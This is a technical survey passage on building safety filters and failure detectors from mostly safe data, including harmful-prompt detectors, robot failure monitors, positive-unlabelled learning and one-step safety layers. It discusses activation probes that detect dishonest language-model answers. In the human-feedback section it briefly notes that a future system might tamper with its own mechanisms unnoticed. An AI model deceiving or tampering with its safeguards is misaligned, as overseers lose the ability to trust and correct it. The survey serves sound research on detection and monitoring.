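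WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have been used to test whether T3 detects harm or an unfamiliar source. But the evaluation in the appendix of *Trust The Typical* again took its safe examples from the general instructions. It counted a WildGuardMix prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or written in an adversarial style, so a detector that flagged a harmless prompt for its style alone would be scored as correct. T3 had an FPR@95 of 37% on the human-labelled set and 28% on a larger set labelled by GPT-4. These results are better than those of the other methods in the comparison, but they do not show which of the two T3 detects.

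The most informative test is OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues trained a separate version of T3 on 3,500 safe prompts that chatbots sometimes refuse by mistake. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a test set of 1,500 more of these prompts and 600 toxic ones. The safe and toxic prompts may still differ in ways unrelated to harm, but both deal with sensitive subjects, so the result is harder to explain by topic alone. The result also suggests that a filter trained only on safe examples needs some from near the boundary. LlamaGuard, which was trained on labelled harmful prompts, had a lower FPR@95, at 15% compared with 25% for T3.

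Another same-source test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. The test treated chosen replies as safe and rejected ones as harmful, and every method scored close to chance. This is weak evidence against T3, because the better of two replies can still be toxic, and some pairs differ by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the result to toxic content in the "safe" half and conclude that T3 depends on carefully selected training data. Yet in their appendix they list HH-RLHF as one of four equal sources of the 40,000 training prompts, while in the main text they name only the other three and say that the training data contained nothing toxic.

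### Detecting failures in robots that copy demonstrations

Xu and colleagues, whose robot failed in six different ways to put a square on a peg, built a detector called FAIL-Detect. It monitors *imitation-learning* policies, which learn to copy human demonstrations, and is trained without any failed runs. As with the grocery robots, a failure here means an unfinished task, not necessarily an accident.

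At each step, FAIL-Detect reduces what the robot observes, what it plans to do, or both, to a single score. Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of doing this. The most consistent, logpZO, uses a neural network that learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into standard normal noise. The network turns each new observation into a noise vector Z, and the score is its squared length, ‖Z‖². Unfamiliar observations tend to give longer vectors than familiar ones, and so higher scores.

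The alarm threshold changes over time, because a score that is normal while the robot grips an object may be unusual while it waits. To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues divide a collection of successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each time t and a scale s(t) for how much the score normally varies. For each run j in the second group, they find the largest deviation above the average at any time:

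Dⱼ = maxₜ (scoreⱼ(t) − μₜ) / s(t).

They choose h so that about 95% of the second group have Dⱼ of at most h. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds μₜ + h·s(t). This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past examples to set limits with a known error rate.

### What calibration on successful runs guarantees

The guarantee comes from ranking the deviations. Suppose the second group has 19 runs and h is the largest of their deviations. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of being the largest and causing a false alarm.

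This 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that might have been collected. There is about a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 come from the 90% of successful runs with the smallest deviations, in which case the detector would flag more than 10% of future successes. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 runs in the second group for their real robots. With 12 runs, even setting the threshold at the largest recorded deviation gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/13, or 7.7%, so guaranteeing 5% would require a threshold above every recorded deviation.

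The argument for the guarantee does not involve failures. The guarantee would hold even if the score were a random number unrelated to the robot. That detector would flag about 5% of successful runs and 5% of failed ones, missing the other 95% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same point as Römer and colleagues, that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed runs.

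The argument about ranks also fails if the objects, the lighting, the camera position or the policy changes, because new successful runs may then tend to have larger deviations than the old ones.

### Detection rates and unfamiliar successes

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes cleared. Chance is 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. A detector that cleared 95% of successes and flagged 57% of failures would score 76%.

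These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, which can be identified only by testing on failed runs. An engineer with data from only safe runs would have to choose a score beforehand. logpZO would have been a good choice because it was among the top three in most comparisons, though it was not always the best.

The robot tests also included changed scenes. In one, the towel started crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, and the policy still folded it correctly in 58% of 50 runs. In another, the robot had to clean up with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones, and one policy succeeded in 76% of 50 runs. When the thresholds came from successful runs in the familiar scene, most scores became less accurate, and in some cases the detector flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, where the camera moved up 10 cm during the run, thresholds from the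 familiar setting still worked well.

Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful but unfamiliar runs were slow or jerky and perhaps justified an alarm. They also tried thresholds based on successful runs in the changed scene. These worked better, but they require someone to run the robot in each new scene before the detector is reliable there.

### Later robot detectors

FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues whose guarantee appears earlier in this report, is meant to distinguish new situations from dangerous ones by combining two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the other measures the policy's uncertainty by sampling many possible actions and checking whether they form a few clear groups or spread out. FIPER adds up each score over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. The table gives averages over three simulated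 and two real tasks, all of which included changed scenes.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | time-varying band | 72% | 84% |
| both scores are high | constant | 59% | 87% |
| both scores are high | separate quantile at each time | 91% | 65% |
| either score is high | time-varying band | 98% | 18% |

The guarantee covers the first two rows, where FIPER misses 28% and 41% of failures. Römer and colleagues emphasise the 91% in the third row, but the threshold used there has no guarantee. It limits the false-alarm rate at each moment separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a run. If the limit is 5% and a run has 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scores at neighbouring moments are usually similar, so the real increase is smaller.

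FIPER flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, even though its threshold was set to guarantee a rate of no more than 10%. The guarantee covers only successes in familiar scenes, and the tests also included unfamiliar ones. The proof also requires separate runs for training the score that detects unfamiliar observations and for setting its threshold, but Römer and colleagues used the same runs for both.

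In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue that an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure for large modern policies, which can handle many new situations. They train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. Each copy produces an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step. Their score, *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD), measures how much the two copies differ in the direction and speed of these steps. A new background object should raise the score only if it affects what the copies would do.

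They set the thresholds with 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot, where the changed scenes had extra objects such as fruit or a pan. Averaged over all the tests, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the older score, logpZO. VFD correctly accepted 81% of successful runs, and logpZO 58%. If these averages cover the same runs, VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, so VFD's advantage came entirely from fewer false alarms.

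Using more copies improves detection but slows the policy. On the real robot, four copies raised the balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%, but the policy took about two and a half times as long to choose an action as it would without a detector. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes a method that estimates a policy's uncertainty while storing at most about 1% as many parameters as a set of trained copies. It also uses 20 runs per task to set its threshold. The trained copies still detected failures better on one of the paper's two groups of simulated tasks.

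Checking for disagreement between copies can also miss errors, because two copies trained on the same data can agree on a wrong action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* treats such steady mistakes separately from erratic behaviour. Its monitor, Sentinel, detects erratic behaviour from sudden changes in the planned actions, and uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress. According to the paper, these two categories may not cover every way a robot can fail.

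## Getting evidence of danger without causing accidents

The robot detectors in the previous section used failed runs only for testing, but evidence about unsafe states can also help with training. An engineer can collect some of it without causing new accidents, by using unlabelled cases, the few failures that have already happened, or a person's judgments of states that the machine has visited or a model has generated.

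### Unlabelled cases

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on safe examples and a second set of cases that nobody has labelled. A filter can gather unlabelled cases at little risk by logging every action that the policy proposes, including those it blocks. If a share θ of these cases is safe, their density is

p(x) = θ p_safe(x) + (1 − θ) p_unsafe(x).

Let ℓ₊ be the classifier's loss on a case if the case is safe, and ℓ₋ its loss if the case is unsafe. The average loss, or *risk*, is

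R = θ E_safe[ℓ₊] + (1 − θ) E_unsafe[ℓ₋].

The second term seems to require unsafe examples. But by the mixture equation it equals E_all[ℓ₋] − θ E_safe[ℓ₋], where E_all is the average over the unlabelled cases, so

R = θ E_safe[ℓ₊ − ℓ₋] + E_all[ℓ₋].

Every average in this formula can come from safe and unlabelled data. The remaining unknown is θ, the share of unlabelled cases that are safe, and the miss rate depends heavily on it. Suppose a filter accepts 95% of held-out safe examples and 70% of the unlabelled cases. If θ is 70%, accepted safe cases make up 66.5% of all unlabelled cases, so the other 3.5% that the filter accepts are unsafe. Unsafe cases make up 30% of the total, so the filter misses about 12% of them. If θ is 60%, it misses about 33%.

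The data alone do not determine θ. Suppose the cart's unlabelled states have values of v²/d spread evenly from 0 to 16, and its safe examples are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Half of the unlabelled states could be safe, with all the unsafe ones above 8. Or only a quarter could be safe, with a third of the unsafe ones below 8 because the floor was wet, which the state does not record. Both possibilities would produce the same data. The data give only an upper limit on θ, because some unsafe states could look the same as safe ones. To choose a value, the engineer needs a further assumption, such as that unsafe cases never occur in some part of the safe range. Under that assumption, θ is the smallest value of p(x)/p_safe(x), which is one half here.

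The formula also requires the safe examples to represent all safe cases in proportion. The careful driver's record does not, because it contains no states with v²/d above 4. Recoverable states between 4 and 8 therefore appear only among the unlabelled cases, as the unsafe states do. The classifier with the lowest estimated risk rejects both, even if the engineer knows the true value of θ. It accepts only states with v² ≤ 4d, as the method of Lee and colleagues did.

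Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on two image and two tabular datasets. No algorithm was best in every case, and some of the early, simple ones did well. Many earlier evaluations had used labelled negative examples to choose settings, although the method is meant to work without them. Wang and colleagues also chose settings using only positive and unlabelled data, by estimating accuracy in a way that again depends on θ.

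On one task with CIFAR-10 photographs, the best algorithm tuned in this way reached 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the best one tuned with true labels. But the accuracy of another algorithm, Holistic-PU, dropped from 82% to 50%. Its other scores show that it labelled nearly every image positive, much like the classifier that accepts everything. On a second CIFAR-10 task, the best accuracy was 79%. A safety filter trained on a careful driver's record would have a harder problem, because these were image-sorting tasks whose positive examples were typical of the positive class.

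A small difference in how the engineer collects the data can also bias the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 logged states are safe, and an expert picks out 450 of those as safe examples. Of the 550 states left over, 450 are safe, which is 82% instead of 90%. An algorithm that treats the leftovers as a fair sample of all states will use the wrong proportion of safe states. Wang and colleagues correct this by putting the labelled examples back into the unlabelled set for the second term of the formula. On the first CIFAR-10 task, this raised the accuracy of the basic method from 80% to 86%.

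*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) does not assume that the safe examples are representative. The method trains a policy to earn reward and keeps the runs in which it earns more than the expert by over a chosen margin. In these runs the policy presumably broke a rule that the expert obeyed, though it is unclear in which states. The method therefore labels states in these runs as unsafe if they are further than a distance d_r from the demonstrations, then trains an ordinary classifier on them and the expert's states.

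Peng and Billard report better results than earlier methods in four test environments, but acknowledge that choosing d_r is difficult because infinitely many constraints fit the demonstrations. The method also depends on how much it allows for a suboptimal expert. The careful driver takes about 3.2 seconds to stop from 10 metres away, while a cart that arrives at the true limit and brakes fully takes 2.2 seconds. Unless the allowance covers this difference, the method will treat a safe stop as evidence of cheating.

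### A few real failures

Most machines that have run for long enough have failed at least a few times. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, showed how to add such cases to Deep SVDD, the one-class method that trains a network φ to map recorded states close to a centre c. Their version, Deep SAD, keeps the penalty ‖φ(x) − c‖² for ordinary data and adds the inverse penalty for each labelled anomaly:

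1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖².

An anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 from c has a loss of 10, and one at a squared distance of 10 has a loss of 0.1, so the network can no longer reduce its total loss to zero by mapping everything to c. An ordinary classifier trained on the same anomalies tends to recognise only new ones that resemble them. Deep SAD still fits a compact region around the normal data, so it can reject a new kind of anomaly if the network maps it far from c.

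*Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) measures how much labelled anomalies help Deep SAD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When one type of clothing was normal, Deep SAD's AUROC was 0.877 with no labelled anomalies, 0.881 when they made up 1% of the training set, and 0.904 at 10%. With three normal types, it was 0.783, 0.835 and 0.845. Results varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the gain of 0.004 means little, but the gains with three normal types are larger. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) found that Deep SAD did worse than originally reported when the anomalies came from several classes.

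Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same imbalance in language models, which produce a lot of acceptable behaviour and, ideally, very little that is dangerous. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, they trained *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They compared training on a few bad examples and many good ones with training on equal numbers of each. The good examples in the unequal sets were 1,750 ordinary emails for the spam probes and 340 honest answers for the dishonesty probes.

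The table shows the average gain from the extra good examples for the five best types of probe. *Recall* is the share of bad cases that a probe catches when it flags 1% of good cases.

| Task | Bad examples in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
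| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

A large safe record is therefore most useful when failures are very scarce. The benefit did not clearly carry over to unfamiliar data. For probes trained on emails, the extra examples lowered recall on spam text messages by 3.1 points with 1 to 10 bad examples and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150. All the probes had at least one bad example, so the experiment does not show how much the first failure adds to a safe-only record.

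Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam emails with these raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell with 10 or 20 times as many, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Some of these were very similar to one another, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that a model may be unable to write varied examples of a danger it barely understands.

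The evidence a crash gives about a physical machine's safe set depends on how the machine was being controlled. If the cart hits the wall from 10 metres away at 12 m/s with its brakes fully on, every rule v² ≤ cd with c of 14.4 or more is wrong. A crash from the same distance at 9 m/s, also with full braking, rules out every c of 8.1 or more and nearly determines the boundary. But if the driver was braking only gently, neither crash shows that the starting state was unrecoverable, since harder braking might have prevented it.

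Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, reverse the usual positive-unlabelled arrangement by labelling the state-action pairs on runs that ended in an unsafe state. They leave everything else unlabelled because it is hard to certify that a pair will never lead to danger. Their classifier compares pairs from the unsafe runs with pairs from all runs to estimate the probability that a given pair leads to an unsafe state. The agent ends a run early when this probability is too high. The agent must have some accidents at the beginning, so the method suits a simulator or a machine whose failures do little damage.

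### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

A person can often recognise danger in a video even if the events in it never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST. The method starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to generate imaginary runs. A person labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe", and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent then plans its actions using the environment model and the predicted labels.

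Random imaginary runs would waste much of the person's time, so ReQueST searches for a run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the run's probability under the model and λ controls how realistic the run must be. J takes four forms in turn. One favours runs on which the networks disagree, which tend to lie near a boundary. Another favours runs with high predicted reward, where a person may spot danger that the networks have missed. The third favours low predicted reward, to collect more unsafe examples, and the fourth favours runs unlike any that the person has already labelled. The high-reward runs address the problem that Saunders and colleagues had with the Blocker, because a person can correct the classifier's mistakes before a real agent exploits them.

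Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who always gave the correct label. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a circular trap. It started in the corner furthest from the trap during training, but next to the trap in the test. Methods that used labels only from real runs never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The questions about disagreement clustered around the edges of the trap and the goal. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows that the agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts.

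This test gives little evidence about learned models, because Reddy and colleagues programmed the map's dynamics by hand. They also set λ to zero, so the questions could cover any position, whether or not the agent could reach it. A second test used a racing game with a model learned from images. The method again did better than asking about real runs, and leaving out the low-reward questions hurt it most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare. But the data for the model came from random driving, which can itself be dangerous.

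Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users and the random exploration with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena, one version of which had a cliff around the edge. Twenty contractors produced the model's training data by exploring the arenas for 160 hours while trying to avoid danger. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching imaginary runs and drawing a curve to rate how good or bad each moment was, with negative values near the edge.

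Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. The ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average while the standard agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every run containing an unsafe state, retrained the model and collected new feedback, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is direct evidence that safe experience and human judgement can replace recorded accidents, at least in a simulated arena. However, the contractors had explored widely, and the model could show states close to the edge even with no falls in its training data. A careful driver's record would not cover such a wide range of states.

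The method also depends on warning signs that people can see. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between safety and an accident. They add that a future system might tamper with its own mechanisms in ways that people fail to recognise.

### Asking about states the machine has visited

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that does not use a model of the dynamics. Between runs, SABRE asks an expert whether particular actions would be safe in states that the agent has already visited. The expert can judge actions that the agent never took.

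SABRE starts with a policy that is known to take only safe actions, such as staying still for a cleaning robot. It also needs a class F of possible safety rules, which must include the true rule. After each batch of answers, it keeps the rules in F that agree with every answer so far. The *region of disagreement* for an action a is

RD(a) = { s : two surviving rules give different answers for a in s }.

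The agent may use only the known safe policy or a policy whose actions are all accepted by every surviving rule. This is the closure rule, except that "unsafe" answers can now eliminate rules that are too permissive. Within these limits, SABRE trains the agent to reach states in the region of disagreement. The agent can enter such a state without trying the uncertain action, and the expert labels that action afterwards. When the region is small enough, SABRE trains a final policy for the task's actual reward.

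Suppose the cart's class is v² ≤ cd with c between 4 and 16, and the cart has visited a state 10 metres from the wall at 6 m/s. Coasting for one second would bring it to 4 metres at the same speed, where v²/d is 9. If the expert calls that state unsafe, c must be below 9. Braking at 1 m/s² instead would leave the cart 4.5 metres away at 5 m/s, where v²/d is about 5.6. If the expert calls that state safe, c is at least 5.6. These two answers narrow the range of c from 4–16 to 5.6–9 without the cart taking an unsafe action.

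If the assumptions hold, the agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, the final policy's expected reward is also within a chosen ε of the best safe policy's. This reward guarantee requires a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reliably finds good policies, and limits on the complexity of the environment and the class of rules. For a task with H steps, the bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε, while the bound on labels grows roughly as H² log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the bound on runs at least tenfold but only about doubles the bound on labels.

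Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with five steps, four actions and 21 hidden states. The agent learned about safety faster on a path with low rewards than on one with high rewards. Over 7,000 runs, SABRE used the informative path first and then found a nearly optimal policy. It took no unsafe actions and requested safety labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

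The main weakness, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, is that F must include the true rule. If part of the cart's track is slippery, no single value of c describes the recoverable set, and the surviving rules may all give a state the same wrong label. SABRE would then not query that state.

Binary answers also carry little information. If the expert instead said that a cart 10 metres away at 6 m/s would stop with exactly 5.5 metres to spare, we could work out that its stopping distance is 4.5 metres. That distance is v²/c, so this one answer would give c = 8. Bennett and colleagues chose binary answers because people find them easier to give.

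### Which evidence reaches the boundary

| Source | What the engineer must supply | New accidents | Evidence near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled cases | representative safe examples and the share of safe cases, or an assumption that determines it | none if the filter blocks the dangerous proposals | only if the safe examples extend that far |
| A few failures | correctly labelled failures | none if the failures have already happened | only from failures that the machine nearly avoided |
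| Imagined behaviour | a model of the dynamics and a person who recognises danger | none if the data for the model are safe | yes, where the model is accurate |
| Visited states | a safe policy, a class containing the true rule and an expert | none if the assumptions hold | yes, because the questions target disagreements |

The last two methods allow questions about the boundary, but a person may not know the answers. A cart 4 metres from the wall at 5.5 m/s can stop in 3.8 metres. At 6 m/s it needs 4.5 metres and will crash. The two carts look almost the same, and someone who has only watched the careful driver has never seen the cart brake at full force. Describing the danger in words, which software can turn into a cost function, leaves the same difficulty. "Do not hit the wall" identifies the failure states but not the unrecoverable ones. Telling the two carts apart requires predicting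 their stopping distances.

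## Checking one step ahead with a learned transition model

A *transition model* is a learned function f̂ that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An engineer can fit one to a record that contains no accidents, because every recorded transition from s to s′ under action a supplies a target. Training minimises the prediction error

L = (1/n) Σ ‖f̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ‖².

Unlike the classifier that accepts everything, a transition model that always predicted the same next state would have a large loss, because the recorded next states differ. Ten thousand transitions are ten thousand separate measurements of how the machine moves.

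Suppose the careful driver's log includes the position of the brake pedal, u, from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed). If the cart slows from 6 to 5.5 m/s in half a second with the pedal at 0.2, it is braking at 1 m/s². A few transitions at other pedal positions are enough to fit the rule that the cart brakes at 5u m/s². The engineer can then predict how the cart will move from a state in which nobody has driven it, such as 10 metres from the wall at 8 m/s.

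### Predicting, testing and choosing

A filter with *one-step lookahead* repeats the same procedure at every decision:

1. List candidate actions, including the one that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the next state for each candidate.
3. Test each predicted state and discard the candidates that fail.
4. Carry out the remaining candidate closest to the proposal.
5. If no candidate remains, use a fallback such as full braking.

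When actions are continuous, the filter cannot list them all. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that searches outwards from the proposed action in several directions and checks each candidate by simulating one step. A later version replaces the simulator with a model learned from recorded data, but it needs data from a grid over the whole state space, which becomes impractical with many state variables.

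Finding a permitted action is easy for some machines. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), the action is the position of a walking robot's next step. The permitted positions form intervals on a line, so the filter moves a forbidden step to the nearest permitted point.

### What the test has to know

The model predicts the state an action leads to, but the filter still needs a rule for deciding whether that state is safe. Three common rules each require different knowledge.

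| Test of the predicted state | What the engineer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No known failure condition holds | a definition of the accident, such as d ≤ 0 | accepts states where an accident is already unavoidable |
| A measured safety signal stays within its limit | a sensor reading and a limit with some margin | the margin must allow for momentum |
| The machine can return to a state known to be safe | some safe states and known ways back to them | rejects safe states with no known way back |

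A cart's failure condition is easy to write down, but a robot with a camera may have to recognise a spill or a broken cup in an image. Engineers often train a classifier for this. *AnySafe* (2025) describes filters trained on images labelled by whether they show a failure. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, also learn their failure test from safe and unsafe trajectories. The lack of unsafe examples is then a problem again, but a smaller one, because the classifier only has to recognise the accident itself, while the transition model predicts the events that lead up to it.

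### Why "no failure at the next step" is too weak

Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 8 m/s, and the policy's proposed action is to coast for the next half-second. The table gives predicted results for several braking rates, assuming the model is exact.

| Braking | Next distance | Next speed | Distance needed to stop | Collision at next step? | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
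| 0 m/s² | 6 m | 8 m/s | 8 m | no | no |
| 1 m/s² | 6.13 m | 7.5 m/s | 7.03 m | no | no |
| 2 m/s² | 6.25 m | 7 m/s | 6.13 m | no | yes |
| 4 m/s² | 6.5 m | 6 m/s | 4.5 m | no | yes |

All four actions pass a test for collisions, so the filter lets the cart coast. Another half-second of coasting brings the cart to 2 metres at 8 m/s without a collision. The filter predicts a crash only at this point, when every available action fails the test.

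Testing for recoverability, v² ≤ 8d, would have ruled out coasting at the first decision and led to braking at 2 m/s², the closest listed action that passes. This test needs only one step of lookahead because every recoverable state has at least one action that leads to another recoverable state. But it requires knowing the braking limit, which the careful driver's record doesn't include.

Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, give a counterexample that involves no momentum in the ordinary sense. Their work concerns cooling in Google's data centres, where a control may take some time to affect the temperature that matters. The example has two state variables, x and y, and a control u:

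next x = x/2 + y,  next y = u.

The system is safe while x is at most 1. It starts at x = 1/2 and y = 0, and the controller chooses u = 1. In the next state x is 1/4, which is within the limit, but y is now 1. One step later x is 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, whatever the controller chooses next. The controller knows the dynamics exactly and there is no noise, so a better model would not help. The control takes two steps to affect x, so checking x one step ahead cannot detect its effect. Any u of at most 7/8 would have kept x within the limit for both steps.

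### A safety layer that predicts a measured signal

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid predicting the whole next state. They predict only a *safety signal* c, a measured quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre. A distance that must stay above a minimum can be handled by reversing its sign. Their model is

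c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa,

where g is a neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and measured signals over recorded transitions.

The *safety layer* then finds the smallest change to the proposed action π(s) that keeps the predicted signal within the limit. If the proposal already passes, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the best action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there is along g, so a = π(s) − λg(s). Putting this into the equation c(s) + g(s)ᵀa = C and solving for λ gives

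λ = max( 0, [c(s) + g(s)ᵀπ(s) − C] / [g(s)ᵀg(s)] ).

For example, suppose a cart's controller sets its speed directly for half a second at a time. With c = −d, where d is the distance to the wall in metres, and C = −1, the cart must stay at least 1 metre from the wall. At 3 metres, the policy proposes 6 m/s, which would take the cart to the wall. Each extra metre per second moves the cart another half-metre, so g = 0.5 and λ = (−3 + 3 + 1)/0.25 = 4. The layer reduces the speed to 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 m/s, and the cart ends exactly 1 metre from the wall.

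When there are several limits, Dalal and colleagues calculate λ for each and apply the correction for the largest. This gives the best action if at most one limit needs correcting at a time. They consider this assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest.

The formula has no term for changes that happen without an action, so when a is zero it predicts that the signal will stay the same. This is correct for a cart whose action is its speed, but a cart whose action is braking covers 4 metres in half a second when it coasts at 8 m/s. The margin has to cover this error as well as the distance needed to stop. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where actions have fairly short-term consequences, and argue that a reasonable margin can account for momentum. For the cart, a margin that works at every speed up to 8 m/s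 would have to be at least 8 metres.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball towards a target by setting its velocity, in one dimension or three. In the others, it steered a spaceship between walls by controlling its engines' thrust. The layer began correcting the ball's movement 0.1 units from the edge of a region one unit wide, and the spaceship's 0.05 units from a wall. For each task, they trained the signal model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons was sufficient.

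With the safety layer, the agent never broke a limit during evaluation in any of ten runs on each task. Dalal and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for coming within a set distance of the walls. They tested six distances, but many episodes still ended in violations. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The other agents kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before they could collect any reward.

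The training episodes used random actions and continued until they reached a time limit or broke a safety limit, so they could include the approach to the boundary. The results therefore do not show that a careful driver's log would be enough. Dalal and colleagues also found that variety in the data mattered more than the model's measured accuracy. When they held one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted its own data better, but the safety layer worked less well than with a new random action at every step.

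### How the safety layer is regarded now

Zhao and colleagues conclude in their 2023 survey that the layer's assumptions do not hold for most real systems. The formula requires the action to have a linear effect on the signal and the safe actions to lie on one side of a flat boundary. A car that can pass an obstacle on either side violates the second requirement because its safe steering angles form two separate ranges.

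*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) used the same linear signal model on the same four tasks. It added the correction to two standard learning algorithms, DDPG (which Dalal and colleagues had used) and SAC. The paper's new method trains a generator to propose actions that the signal model predicts to be safe, and corrects any that still fail. The table shows the percentage of training episodes that ended in a violation.

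| Task | DDPG with correction | SAC with correction | Generator with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball, three dimensions | 16.0% | 23.2% | 0.4% |
| Spaceship in a corridor | 54.3% | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Spaceship in an arena | 51.7% | 13.6% | 10.8% |

These violations happened after the correction, either because the signal model wrongly predicted that the corrected action was safe or because no action would have passed the check. The spaceship tasks, where the action is a force and momentum matters, remained difficult for all three methods. Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations, but they counted evaluation episodes, whereas Brahmanage and colleagues counted training episodes, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the original result seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

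The correction step has remained in use more than the linear signal model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes replacing a proposed action with the closest safe one as a widely used approach. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, but replaces the safety signal with a learned Lyapunov function, whose value must keep decreasing for the system to settle.

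The correction can make learning harder. In the example above, the layer turns proposals of 5, 6 and 7 m/s into the same 4 m/s, so all three earn the same reward, which doesn't indicate which proposal was closest to being acceptable. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that there may be no permitted action, and that strict limits can suppress exploration. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends measuring how much the layer changes each action relative to the size of the proposal, which is one third for a change from 6 to 4 m/s. A high value may be acceptable early in training, but in a finished system it means the policy has not learned the limits and depends on the layer.

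### Returning to a state already known to be safe

In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that starts with a set of states known to be safe and known ways of moving between them. The agent counts a new state as safe if it is certain that it can get back to this set. It takes an action only if every outcome it considers possible is safe in this sense. This test needs neither a list of failure states nor a safety signal.

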